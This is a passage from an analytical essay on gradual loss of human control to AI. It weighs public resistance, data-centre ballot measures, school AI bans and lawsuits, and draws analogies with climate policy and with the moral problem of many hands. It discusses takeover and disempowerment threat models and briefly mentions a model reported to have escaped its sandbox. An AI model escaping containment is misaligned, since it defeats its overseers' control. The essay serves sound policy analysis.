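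A true warning can still come too late. If a government needs ten years to retrain officials and rebuild a public service, a warning five years before the last chance doesn't leave enough time. The alternative to waiting for a warning is to set a limit well short of where the threshold might be, as the self-torturer does when he settles on 300 before he starts. But someone who took Park and colleagues' range seriously would start protecting human skills at 0.80, and if the true threshold were 0.92, people would have spent years doing work by hand that they could safely have delegated.

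## Public resistance as a source of clear decisions

In the threshold model, the pressure to delegate rises and human influence falls, but nobody gets angry. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences finds much the same gap in accounts of gradual loss of control. He looks closely at two of them, Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario and *Gradual Disempowerment*. Both contain plenty of feedback, but in his reading it only makes matters worse. In Kasirzadeh's story, for example, distrust leads to riots, which keep governments too busy to cooperate. Little in either account pushes the other way, and people become "relatively static onlookers".

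This is less true of the other gradual stories. Some states in *What failure looks like* restrict AI, and some citizens in the production web ask for a shutdown, but their resistance fails. So even if Jedlička is right that people will resist, it still matters whether they can win.

### How people might push back

Jedlička starts with how people interpret events, because they respond to what they think is happening. If enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their savings and the bank fails. Similarly, if a company blames AI for layoffs caused by bad management, the public may turn against AI. A government could therefore face a revolt over problems AI didn't cause, and AI could do real harm without provoking one.

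Beliefs like these can lead people to organise. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", made up of AI companies and everyone whose living depends on them, opposed by a movement of people who have lost jobs or independence. Each side gives the other a reason to organise further. Many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled, and he thinks they may be better placed to organise than workers in earlier waves of automation.

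Some early decisions will be hard to undo. Clarke treats this lock-in mostly as a trap, but Jedlička treats it more neutrally. Whether companies publish their models' weights, for example, can shape the industry for years, and a good early rule could last as long as a bad one.

Jedlička also doubts that people everywhere would lose influence in the same way, because countries will differ. The European Union's long tradition of protecting workers might help it absorb job losses with less conflict, while the Chinese Communist Party can control both the use of AI and public debate about it.

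His last two mechanisms are psychological. In one study he cites, children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't even talk. People who grow up attached to such machines may later defend them. But people who feel that something is taking away their freedom often try to win it back, which psychologists call reactance. An AI carer that seems to watch its users or order them about could provoke this reaction.

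Jedlička argues that these mechanisms would make the future branch, reverse or change suddenly. He calls one such change the "social singularity", the point at which people's reactions to the *expected* arrival of very powerful AI become strong enough to redirect AI development. If people believed a forecast that they would lose control, their reaction could then make the forecast false.

Jedlička makes a good case that the path to losing control won't be smooth. But a path with detours can still lead to the same place, as it does for Critch's walkers, who wander off and then hurry to rejoin the group. Jedlička doesn't say when each mechanism would be decisive, and he admits that a failed uprising can strengthen the people it was meant to remove.

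### Looms and railway gauges

Two of Jedlička's historical examples give some idea of when resistance works. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as Luddites broke the machines that threatened their trade, and in the 1830s farm workers broke threshing machines. Both groups actively resisted, yet Jedlička grants that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. The Luddites had no power to forbid new looms from replacing the ones they broke, and a mill owner who gave in to them would still have had to compete with those who didn't.

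The other example is railway gauge, the width of the track. Britain's early railway companies fought over which gauge to use until Parliament settled the dispute with the Gauge Act of 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before its Civil War, and the Union's victory greatly helped make one of them standard. These outcomes lasted because every new mile of track and every new engine made changing gauge more expensive.

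The Gauge Act came from an identifiable body with the authority to bind every company, which the Luddites lacked. But Jedlička presents the Act as a political decision and doesn't suggest that popular resistance brought it about. It also settled only how Britain would build its railways, not whether to have them. The American case fits even less well, because the Civil War wasn't fought over track widths.

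Two examples can't establish a rule, but they suggest that resistance is more likely to last if it reaches someone whose decisions bind everyone, and does so before too much has been built. They also suggest checking whether any victory settled the main question or only a detail.

### A backlash that makes things worse

Resistance can also reach somebody with authority and lead them to make a bad decision. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist affiliated with Harvard and OpenAI, imagines this in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory. He lists several ways the arrival of very capable AI could end badly, including terrorism, misaligned systems and a small group seizing power. If it does end badly, he guesses that the cause will be a "hot mess", a combination of many factors with no single event to blame. He compares it to the First World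 War, which no party intended to become a four-year global conflict.

In Barak's example, people blame AI for job losses, fairly or not. Public anger slows data centre construction, so computing power runs short and AI companies reserve it for their richest clients, which worsens inequality. Then terrorists use AI in a serious attack. The US government panics and keeps all new models from the public, while the labs keep using them for research and the government uses them for national security. Rumours spread about what the hidden systems can do. China stops sharing its models and begins a secret programme. Eventually, one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and gives in to the temptation to strike first.

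Although this disaster has no single cause, identifiable people make several decisions along the way. Officials choose what to restrict, and at the end a leader decides whether to attack. The leader's choice is at least as clear as the committee's vote in *AI 2027*, but by then the two countries already fear each other.

The officials' choice shows how resistance can create a decision point. Before the attack, a government that wanted to restrict AI would probably have had to argue for months with companies and other ministries. Afterwards, an already angry public expects the government to act immediately. Perhaps for the first time, the government has the authority to do so and can withstand the political consequences.

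The same pressure makes the officials choose badly. They have little time to find out which models are dangerous, so they restrict all of them. This still leaves AI in use for weapons and for building its successors, which Barak considers the riskiest applications. Faults there can go unnoticed because millions of outside users aren't looking at the results. He would prefer narrow restrictions aimed at measured dangers, which a government could choose even in a panic if someone had done the measuring beforehand.

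Barak is also wary of a general pause, because companies that stopped training new models but kept selling existing ones might compete even harder for customers before the pause ended. He still thinks a pause that outsiders could verify should be an option. Barak is affiliated with OpenAI, which sells access to its models, so he has some interest in keeping them widely available. But his point about panic would hold even if the models should be much less available than they are.

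### Forty votes against data centres

Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026) reports that American voters took the restrictive side in 40 of the 41 local ballot measures on data centres decided on November 3, 2026. They approved 17 full or partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding, such as votes against statements of support. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

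Citizens' petitions put 31 of the 38 measures known by September on the ballot, according to *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026). People worried about a gradual change had turned it into a question with a date and a binding answer, which supports Jedlička's argument.

But voters were mostly deciding where data centres should go. Fox Business' *Voters reject data center expansion across US* (2026) lists energy bills, land use, local control and the economic impact of AI among their concerns. A town that bans data centres can still have a bank, hospital and police force that rely on AI running elsewhere.

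Local bans on data centers could affect AI development as a whole if companies ran out of places to build. Suppose companies want 10 new sites and 30 towns would suit them. The first 20 refusals might cause delays or push companies to more expensive land, but they could still build all 10. The 21st would leave them one site short. John Kump argues in the newsletter essay *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (2026) that data centers have so far gone wherever people are unable to refuse them. If so, the votes have shifted the burden to those places more than they have reduced it.

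One of the less dramatic results may be more useful as a model. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voters' approval for any development that exceeds 50 acres, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Residents don't have to notice a gradual trend or start a new petition each time. A city or country could write a similar rule for handing public decisions to AI, although it would be harder to agree on what to measure.

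### School bans in New York and Los Angeles

The two largest American school districts announced restrictions on AI on September 2. As Mills Rodrigo (2026) describes in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, New York City banned student-facing AI up to eighth grade for the school year and allowed older students a limited set of approved tools. Los Angeles barred all of its roughly 378,000 students from using generative AI on district devices for a year.

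Resistance clearly changed the outcome in New York. In March, the district had proposed leaving most decisions about students' use of AI to individual teachers. Parents and teachers objected, the chancellor admitted that the draft "missed the mark", and the final policy was much stricter. The officials had the authority to decide and had heard the arguments, and schools can manage a year without chatbots in class.

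These bans concern how children use AI, but they have more to do with human control than the data-centre votes do. In Park and colleagues' model, people who had to do some tasks themselves kept more of the skills they would need to take work back from AI. A school that makes children write their own essays applies the same remedy on a small scale.

The effect may be slight, though. Ross (2026) points out in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean* that students can still use the same tools at home. Both districts have also blocked AI before. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York followed a month later, but by May 2023 New York's chancellor wanted to "embrace" it.

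### A lawsuit about development itself

On November 12, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They sued under California's law against unfair business practices. The nonprofits warn of a permanent loss of human control and quote company leaders on the danger.

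A judge who granted the request would be an unusually clear decision-maker. The order would bind five competitors, so none would have to fear that the other four would overtake it if it held back. Karnofsky's B asks for something close to this, a rule that covers every company.

Whether the judge has this power is much less certain. A law about unfair business practices is an unlikely tool for deciding the future of a technology, and the companies will presumably argue that the decision belongs to legislators. An order also wouldn't bind developers in China. Specialists disagree about the evidence on future systems, and a court would have to weigh it with each side presenting only the experts who help its case.

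So far the suit is only a request for a decision, and other plaintiffs have made narrower requests. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that in September, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values. A court may find it easier to impose a condition like that than a complete freeze.

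After Florida's motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. But Alex Heath had already reported a pause in August, after a model escaped its sandbox, so the timing doesn't show that the lawsuit caused the pause. Litigation may still have made the pause more attractive or harder to end.

### Why resistance might work now and fail later

Supporters of the gradual accounts can accept that people will resist and still argue that much of the resistance will be misdirected. People notice a higher electricity bill sooner than they notice that officials have stopped questioning an AI system's advice. A movement could win nearly every vote on data centres while human influence over banks, ministries and armies kept shrinking.

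Competition can also undo a victory, as it does for the stricter countries in the production web. The differences between countries that Jedlička points to therefore make it more likely that some country will restrain AI, but also that another will benefit from not doing so.

The most serious reply, and the central claim of *Gradual Disempowerment*, is that resistance may lose its power as states and companies come to need people less. Jedlička mentions the film and television writers who went on strike and demanded rules on AI, but such a strike hurts a studio only while the studio needs writers.

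Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues assume AI-equipped security forces would contain a revolt, and nobody has shown that they would. But he also thinks the decline could go on for a long time before unrest suddenly breaks out. If people wait that long, the state may have much less reason to give way than it would have had earlier.

Barak is more optimistic about voters. He thinks that while democracy lasts, a government will have to respond if AI causes most people economic pain. In Duvenaud's story, voters also live in a democracy, but each government they elect finds that it can't deliver what it promised. They disagree about whether a government that wants to help will still be able to.

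### What evidence would favour each side

The events of 2026 can't settle this, because both sides would expect resistance to work now. AI companies still need land and permits, and governments still need taxpayers.

Total computing power would be more informative than the number of local bans. If it grew more slowly as towns refused data centers, that would suggest that scattered resistance can slow AI development itself. If construction moved elsewhere and computing power grew as planned, the accounts of gradual loss of control would look stronger. Jedlička's case would also be stronger if campaigners moved on from opposing buildings to arguing about which decisions people should keep, and if the resulting rules survived after a rival without them had pulled ahead.

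To test the claim about fading leverage, researchers could instead compare how often, over time, concessions go to workers whose jobs AI can largely do and to workers whose jobs it can't. If the first group began to lose its strikes but kept winning through courts and elections, people would still have a way to correct the system. Losses in courts and elections too would give *Gradual Disempowerment* much better support than it has now.

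A smaller test will come in 2027, when the restrictions in New York and Los Angeles expire. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition if the districts try to drop them as they did in 2023. If the two districts kept the limits after a year in which most others had let students use AI, that would modestly support Jedlička.

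## Climate policy and turning points found in hindsight

Most AI decisions of 2026 are too recent for anyone to know which will matter. Climate change offers a longer record. Greenhouse gases build up gradually from billions of engines, furnaces and fields, and no single tonne does noticeable harm. Yet people who look back over almost fifty years of climate policy often name particular meetings and votes at which governments could have changed course. These may have been real decision points, or they may only look like turning points to people who know what happened afterwards.

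### Noordwijk, November 1989

The best-known candidate for a turning point in climate policy is a conference of environment ministers in Noordwijk, in the Netherlands. Nathaniel Rich's *Losing Earth* (2018), a history that filled an issue of the *New York Times Magazine*, presents it as the end of a decade in which the world almost solved climate change.

More than 60 countries sent delegations. The Dutch environment minister proposed that they freeze greenhouse gas emissions at 1990 levels by 2000. Activists in the corridors wanted a stronger target from an earlier conference in Toronto, a 20% cut by 2005. Either target would have gone into a ministerial statement, which negotiators would have used as the basis for a treaty. Most delegates arrived ready to sign the Dutch proposal.

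The United States did not support the proposed freeze on emissions. President George H. W. Bush had promised to lead on global warming but took little interest in it, and when his advisers disagreed he told them to work it out among themselves. John Sununu, his chief of staff, thought the climate models far too crude to justify changing economic policy. William Reilly, head of the Environmental Protection Agency, wanted Bush to act. Sununu didn't trust Reilly to negotiate, so he sent the president's science adviser, Allan Bromley, with him. In a closed session that ran past midnight, Bromley forced the conference to drop the freeze, and Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union went along with it. The final statement said only that "many" nations supported stabilising emissions, without naming the nations or the level.

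Rich writes that the major powers had come "within several signatures" of endorsing a binding framework. He also claims that warming could have stayed below 1.5°C if the world had frozen emissions and cut them by 20% by 2005. But that 20% cut was the Toronto target, and the target Bromley blocked was the weaker Dutch one.

### Would a signature have mattered?

Noordwijk does well on three of the four tests. Bush had the authority to overrule Sununu. He had enough evidence to act on, since the NASA scientist James Hansen had told Congress the year before that warming had begun. The consequences also looked bearable, because several prominent Republicans were calling for climate policy and the statement itself would not have closed any coal mines.

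It is much harder to say what signing would have achieved. Rich puts carbon dioxide emissions at just over 20 billion tonnes in 1990 and 32.5 billion in 2017. If emissions rose steadily between those years, a freeze kept by every country from 1990 would have avoided about 170 billion tonnes by 2017. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates in its *Emissions Gap Report 2026* that emitting 200 billion tonnes adds about 0.1°C to peak warming. The freeze alone would therefore have prevented less than a tenth of a degree of warming by 2017. Most of the benefit Rich describes would have had to come from later, stricter agreements.

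Sununu doubts that those would have followed. Rich quotes him as saying that a strict global deal "couldn't have happened" because countries' interests conflicted. Sununu has an obvious reason to think so, but Mother Jones' *The Times Fails to Name and Shame Climate Villains* (2018), though critical of him, grants that he has a point. If one country's leadership were enough, cutting emissions would not still be so difficult. The same article criticizes Rich for never asking whether a stronger agreement could have changed China's or India's use of fossil fuels. Aronoff (2018), in *What the 'New York Times' Climate Blockbuster Missed*, similarly argues that Rich's story illustrates American failures rather than global ones.

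Other critics think Rich blames the oil and coal companies too little. He says their coordinated effort to confuse the public began at the end of 1989, and he puts much of the blame on people's indifference to the future. Jacobin's *How Not to Talk About Climate Change* (2018) rejects his appeal to human nature, and campaigners quoted in Common Dreams' *NYT Magazine's #LosingEarth Receives Scathing Reviews From Climate Action Movement* (2018) accuse his article of covering up organised denial. The Pump Handle, a public health blog, stresses industry's pressure on politicians, including a campaign that turned Republicans against climate action.

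Rich's dates partly support these critics. Six weeks after Hansen's testimony in 1988, an Exxon manager urged the company to emphasise scientific uncertainty, and a month before Noordwijk, scientists allied with an industry lobbying group were casting doubt in national publications. The effort was still small (the American Petroleum Institute had set aside about $100,000 for the issue) and probably doesn't explain what Bromley did. But any treaty would have had to survive the industry's later opposition. The industry helped defeat an energy tax in 1993, and its lobbying group later spent $13 million on a single advertising campaign against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions limits for rich countries.

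The 1992 UN climate convention, the agreement that governments did reach, set no binding limits for individual countries and had no means of enforcement (ADST, *Negotiating the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, 2015). Bush had a real choice about a statement in 1989, but whether that choice could have affected the climate depends on what a dozen other governments, and later American presidents, would have done with the statement.

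### Three later candidates

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which opposed any treaty that bound rich countries without also binding developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution had no legal force, but a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Even with the support of the five senators who didn't vote, ratification would have required 62 of the other 95 to change their minds. The Senate as a whole had the authority to choose differently and could have known enough to do so. But no single senator could have changed the result, and those from coal states would have risked their seats by trying. The likely effect of ratifying was also modest, since the Kyoto Protocol required rich countries to cut emissions by only about 5% from 1990 levels.

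The Copenhagen summit of December 2009 could have had a far larger effect, because the leaders of nearly all the big emitters were there and knew the science well. But the summit worked by consensus among more than 190 countries, so no leader or small group could decide the outcome. President Barack Obama couldn't promise cuts that the Senate had not approved, and China refused binding limits on its emissions. In the last hours, the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a short accord with a 2°C goal and voluntary pledges. A few countries objected, so the conference "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it.

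The third candidate is the American cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited total emissions and let companies trade permits. It passed the House of Representatives by 219 votes to 212 in 2009, but the Democratic leader in the Senate gave it up in July 2010 because he couldn't find the 60 votes he needed. Of the three candidates, this is the clearest case of people having the authority to choose, since a handful of senators decided the matter. Many of them came from states with coal mines or heavy industry, and unemployment was above 9%, so supporting the bill was politically risky. The bill's effect may also have been smaller than supporters believed. It aimed to bring emissions 17% below their 2005 level by 2020, and they fell by about a fifth without it, thanks partly to cheap natural gas and then to the pandemic. The much tighter limits planned for later decades would have mattered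 more, if later Congresses had kept them.

In these cases, the options most likely to be adopted would have changed relatively little, while an agreement that could have changed much more required many governments to join at once. The companies in Critch's production web face the same difficulty.

### What a later start costs

People who describe these episodes as last chances tend to picture a door closing. The figures look more like a rising price.

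UNEP (2019) calculated that emissions would have to fall by 7.6% a year from 2020 to 2030 to get on track for 1.5°C. If serious action had begun in 2010, just after Copenhagen, 3.3% a year would have been enough, as Galey and Hood (2019) report in *Slash emissions now or face climate disaster, UN warns*. The later start requires faster cuts because it halves the time available and begins from a higher level. Both rates lead to annual emissions of about 25 billion tonnes, counting all greenhouse gases by their warming effect. Ten years of 7.6% cuts would reach that level from the 55.3 billion tonnes emitted in 2018. Twenty years of 3.3% cuts would reach it from about 49 billion tonnes, an estimate for 2010 made by working back from 2018 at the decade's average growth of 1.5% a year.

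| Cuts begin in | Goal | Average cut per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2°C | 0.7% |
| 2020 | 2°C | 2.7% |
| 2010 | 1.5°C | 3.3% |
| 2020 | 1.5°C | 7.6% |
| 2025 | Peak at 1.7–1.8°C, back to 1.5°C by 2100 | 5.7% |

The last row comes from UNEP's 2026 edition, published in October. The task looks easier than it did in 2019 because UNEP has changed the goal. Emissions reached 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, and UNEP now considers it impossible to avoid exceeding 1.5°C by more than 0.1°C. In the new pathway, warming goes well past 1.5°C and then returns to it. This requires emissions to fall by 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035, compared with 2025, while national pledges would deliver 11–15% by 2035 even if countries kept them all. The shortfall in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes against the new pathway, compared with 25 billion against the pathway in last year's edition.

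So one option did close between the two editions. Nobody can say exactly when, partly because that depends on how fast analysts think economies could realistically change. The broader choice is still open, but the remaining options are worse. Every five years of emissions at today's level add about 0.1°C to the peak. Returning to 1.5°C would also mean removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century. IANS's *UNEP report lays out emission cuts needed for return to 1.5 degrees* (2026) equates that amount with about eight years of recent emissions, and nobody knows whether removing it is feasible.

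*Limiting Overshoot*, another UNEP report, says that people must not treat passing 1.5°C as a point of no return, according to Common Dreams. That is right about the temperature, which can come back down, but some of the damage will be permanent. UNEP warns of irreversible changes in ice sheets, permafrost and coral. A country that sinks under the sea in 2070 would still be underwater if the average temperature returned to 1.5°C in 2100.

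### Emissions already built in

Delay makes cutting emissions more expensive, partly because of carbon lock-in, the tendency of economies built around fossil fuels to keep using them. Power stations, roads and boilers last for decades, and engineers, suppliers and lawmakers adapt to them.

When a planning office approves a coal plant that emits 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and runs for 40 years, it commits the world to 160 million tonnes, nearly all of it released long after the officials have retired. Before construction, refusing the plant costs the difference between coal and the next cheapest source of power. Ten years later, closing it also means writing off most of the investment and finding new work for the staff. The emissions are spread over decades, but they are cheapest to prevent when an official decides, on a specific date, whether to approve the plant.

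Researchers add up such commitments by assuming that owners will run existing equipment for its normal lifetime. In 2019, Dan Tong and colleagues put the world's total at about 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That was more than the 420–580 billion tonnes they thought the world could still emit with a reasonable chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C. Owners can avoid some of those emissions by closing plants early, as many have, if somebody bears the loss.

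Lock-in can also help cut emissions. In 2000, Germany passed a law that guaranteed solar producers a good price for their electricity for 20 years. The resulting demand helped manufacturers grow and cut costs, which made solar power attractive in countries without such a law. IIASA's *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026) reports that renewable electricity capacity has grown three times faster than expected since the Paris Agreement of 2015. Histories of missed chances concentrate on summits and may overlook Germany's law, an ordinary piece of legislation that did more than most summits.

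### How hindsight distorts the search

All these judgments come from people who know what happened next. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed how much such knowledge affects judgment. He gave students a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked them to rate the likelihood of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. He told one group nothing about how the war ended, and told each of four other groups that a different outcome had occurred.

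Students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, while those who believed the British had won put it at about 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the average estimate was about 21% among students who didn't know the ending and 38% among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Believing in an ending also affected which facts in the passage students considered important. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but knowing it still raised their estimates, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias.

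The bias can mislead people about missed turning points in two ways. It makes the danger look more obvious than it was, so we conclude too easily that the people in charge met the test of knowledge. Rich writes that nearly everything we understand about global warming "was understood in 1979". That is fair for the basic physics, but it doesn't show how certain the science looked to a president who was also hearing from other advisers. The bias also makes the actual outcome look inevitable, which helps Sununu's case. Once we know that thirty years of talks failed to stop emissions from rising, it is hard to imagine that they could have succeeded.

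A disciplined counterfactual is meant to guard against both mistakes. It starts from what people wrote at the time, because memories can change over decades. It also changes as little as possible, so for Noordwijk we might suppose only that Bush telephones Bromley and tells him to sign. We then trace the consequences through every later obstacle. The statement has to become a binding treaty, the Senate has to ratify it, large developing countries have to accept limits, and governments have to tighten them. If each step had a 60% chance once the one before it had succeeded, the chance of all four would have been about 13%. The call might still have been well worth making, but that chance is far too low to justify the phrase "almost stopped climate change".

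Forecasts are better evidence than reconstructions made afterward. UNEP's early reports estimated what emissions would be in 2020 if the world did nothing new. By 2019, emissions were almost exactly at that level, according to UNEP's *From "lost decade" of climate action, hope emerges* (2019). Hindsight can't explain the match, because UNEP had published the forecast years earlier. AI companies and governments could write down now what they expect to happen if they don't act, and what would show that they were wrong.

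### The treaty that worked

Governments did stop one slow atmospheric problem. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in fridges and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. *Enter the Earth System* recounts how countries built an international regime between 1983 and 1988 to deal with the problem. Its centrepiece was the Montreal Protocol, which two dozen countries signed in September 1987.

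Authority was unusually concentrated when governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the governments of the countries they operated in took part in the negotiations. DuPont, the largest producer, had come to support international limits and was looking for substitutes, so the cost was bearable. Governments signed before researchers had settled what caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which British scientists had reported in 1985.

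The first version of the Montreal Protocol was too weak to save the ozone layer. It required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century. After Noordwijk, Rafe Pomerance, the main activist in Rich's story, recalled that the protocol had begun with large loopholes, and hoped that a climate treaty might improve in the same way. In 1990, governments agreed to phase CFCs out completely by 2000, and two years later they brought the date forward to 1996. They also set up a fund to help poorer countries switch. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, which made staying out expensive, much as a penalty for rushing changes the prisoner's dilemma. Scientists now expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by the 2060s.

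Montreal is good evidence that a gradual problem can have a decision point. But the signing became a turning point largely because governments kept strengthening the treaty afterwards. If they had stopped in 1987, historians might now list Montreal among the missed opportunities. Similarly, a signed statement at Noordwijk might have become a turning point like Montreal, or another promise that nobody kept.

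### How far the comparison with AI goes

Some AI researchers make the comparison with climate change themselves, usually to argue that AI is the harder problem. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues warned that the world took decades to confront climate change, and that decades could be too long for AI. Five years of delay on climate policy adds about 0.1°C of warming, but AI changes so quickly that ChatGPT didn't exist five years ago. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the first warning about ozone and took several more years to become strong enough. On that schedule, an AI treaty might arrive after companies had replaced their models dozens of times.

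Hinton told Reuters in 2023 that it is easy to recommend what to do about climate change, because people can stop burning carbon, but that with AI it isn't at all clear. UNEP can also add up emissions in tonnes every year and compare the total with a target, but there is no agreed unit for human influence, and even perplexity set off an argument about tokens within days. Good measurement may not be enough, however. The 2026 edition was UNEP's seventeenth gap report, and global emissions are still higher than when the series began.

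AI looks easier to limit than emissions because fewer actors are involved. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes a year while 124 others added 7.2 billion, according to UNEP. Only a few companies in two countries build the most capable AI models, and even fewer make the machines used to produce their chips. In this respect, AI is closer to the CFC industry than to the world's users of coal. But DuPont's substitutes let people keep using fridges without CFCs, and AI has no obvious counterpart. A company that wants AI to do a worker's job wants the same capability that worries the people who would limit it.

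The biggest difference is that AI could take over work inside the institutions that have to act, by drafting laws, advising ministers and replacing civil servants. Carbon dioxide can't do this, although profits from oil and coal have influenced politics, as the campaign against the Kyoto Protocol shows. If a government only gets serious about emissions in 2035, it will face a larger bill than it would today, but it will still have voters, tax officials and courts to help it pay.

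If the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* is right, a government that waits until 2035 to deal with AI could face a harder problem with fewer means of solving it. Its officials might rely on AI to tell them whether there was a problem, and, as in the threshold model, measures that would once have worked might no longer be enough. So although the climate record supports the claim that it is rarely too late to act, that claim applies to AI only as long as people keep the institutions they would need to act.

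## Who is responsible when many people each did a little

Anyone who thinks the Noordwijk conference failed for bad reasons can blame Sununu, Bromley or the president who let them decide. But in most gradual stories about AI, thousands of people contribute to the loss of control, and nearly all of them do something lawful and fairly ordinary. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called the difficulty of assigning blame in such cases the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials shape a policy that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result.

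*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a 2015 book by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, defines the problem more strictly. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the problem arises when we can reasonably hold a group responsible for an outcome but not any individual. The book also separates five meanings of "responsible". Three concern the past: having to explain what happened, deserving blame for it, and having to pay for it. Two concern the future: having a duty to bring something about, and being the kind of person who takes on such duties with good judgment.

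A case can leave a responsibility gap in one sense but not in another. If a company compensates everyone its factory poisoned, it has taken financial responsibility, even if nobody deserves blame. In stories of gradual loss of control, the lack of anyone with a duty to prevent it matters more than the lack of anyone to blame, because if people lose control for good, blame will come too late to change anything.

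### How everyone can have an excuse

Philosophers usually blame a person for an outcome only if she contributed to it, knew or should have known what she was contributing to, was free to act differently, and did something wrong.

An insurance company might let AI settle its claims because its rivals already do, and then dismiss the assessors who used to hear appeals.

| Person | What they did | Condition that seems to fail |
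|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Wrote the software that ranks claims | Knowledge: nobody told her the assessors would go |
| Chief executive | Dismissed the assessors | Freedom: rivals had cut their prices and customers were leaving |
| Pension fund with 0.5% of the shares | Voted for the plan | Contribution: the plan would have passed anyway |
| Customer | Bought the cheapest policy | Wrongdoing: there is nothing wrong with saving money |

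Ten years later, every insurer has done the same. Nobody can tell whether a refused claim was fair, and nobody is left who could train new assessors. The insurers could have funded a shared appeals panel for perhaps 1% of their premiums, so together they did something wrong. Van de Poel and his co-authors describe a category of groups that have no common aim but that we can still reasonably expect to organise to prevent a harm. Five insurers with a trade association fit this category well, much better than their millions of customers do.

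Some of these excuses look weaker when we describe the outcome more narrowly, as Thompson (2014) advises in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*. It is hard to name the person who caused the environmental damage from a huge oil spill, but easier to find out who skipped the usual safety checks on the well. Similarly, nobody at the insurer caused "the loss of human control", but the chief executive did dismiss the last assessor without checking whether anyone could still overturn a decision. Competition may have forced her to automate most claims, but it probably didn't force her to dismiss every assessor.

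Thompson also thinks ignorance is a limited excuse. An executive can be responsible without foreseeing exactly what a particular subordinate will do, because some failures are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, similarly think philosophers conclude too quickly that no individual is responsible.

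This only partly closes the gap. As Thompson admits, the harm can be greater than all the individual faults put together. The chief executive deserves blame for a careless dismissal, but that fault is small compared with the harm of an industry that no one can check.

### The harmless torturers

The pension fund's excuse is harder to answer, because it seems true that its vote made no difference. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known version of this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns the switch on an instrument a thousand times until the pain is severe. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand instruments, in the wording quoted by New Statesman's *Reviewing politics*. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. This is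 the same problem as the self-torturer's dial, except that a different person makes each turn.

Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks what puts an act in the set. If pressing my button changes nothing, I can say that the other 999 torturers did the harm and that my act was not part of the set.

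In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) rejects the claim that no single act matters. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. One purchase in 25 causes 25 more chickens to be raised and killed, and the rest affect none. A customer who doesn't know where the count stands has a 1/25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, so the expected harm is the suffering of one chicken. More generally, if *n* people together do harm *B* and gain benefit *g*, each causes an expected harm of *B*/*n* for a benefit of *g*/*n*. If the total harm outweighs the total benefit, each act therefore does more harm than good on average.

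Kagan argues instead that the torturers case is impossible. A victim asked at every setting whether he is in pain would say no at zero and yes at 1,000. If no two neighbouring settings felt different, he would have to give the same answer all the way up. So at least one turn of the dial must make a difference he can feel, and each torturer risks being the one who makes it.

### When the threshold comes only once

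Kagan's argument works less well for a point of no return, because a country loses the ability to take work back from AI only once, while the butcher reaches a new threshold every 25 chickens.

Suppose 1,000 public offices are each deciding whether to replace their trained staff with AI. Each office that does so would save £10 million. If too many do it, the country loses the ability to reverse the change, and that loss costs £50 billion. The threshold for "too many" is equally likely to be any number from 301 to 700.

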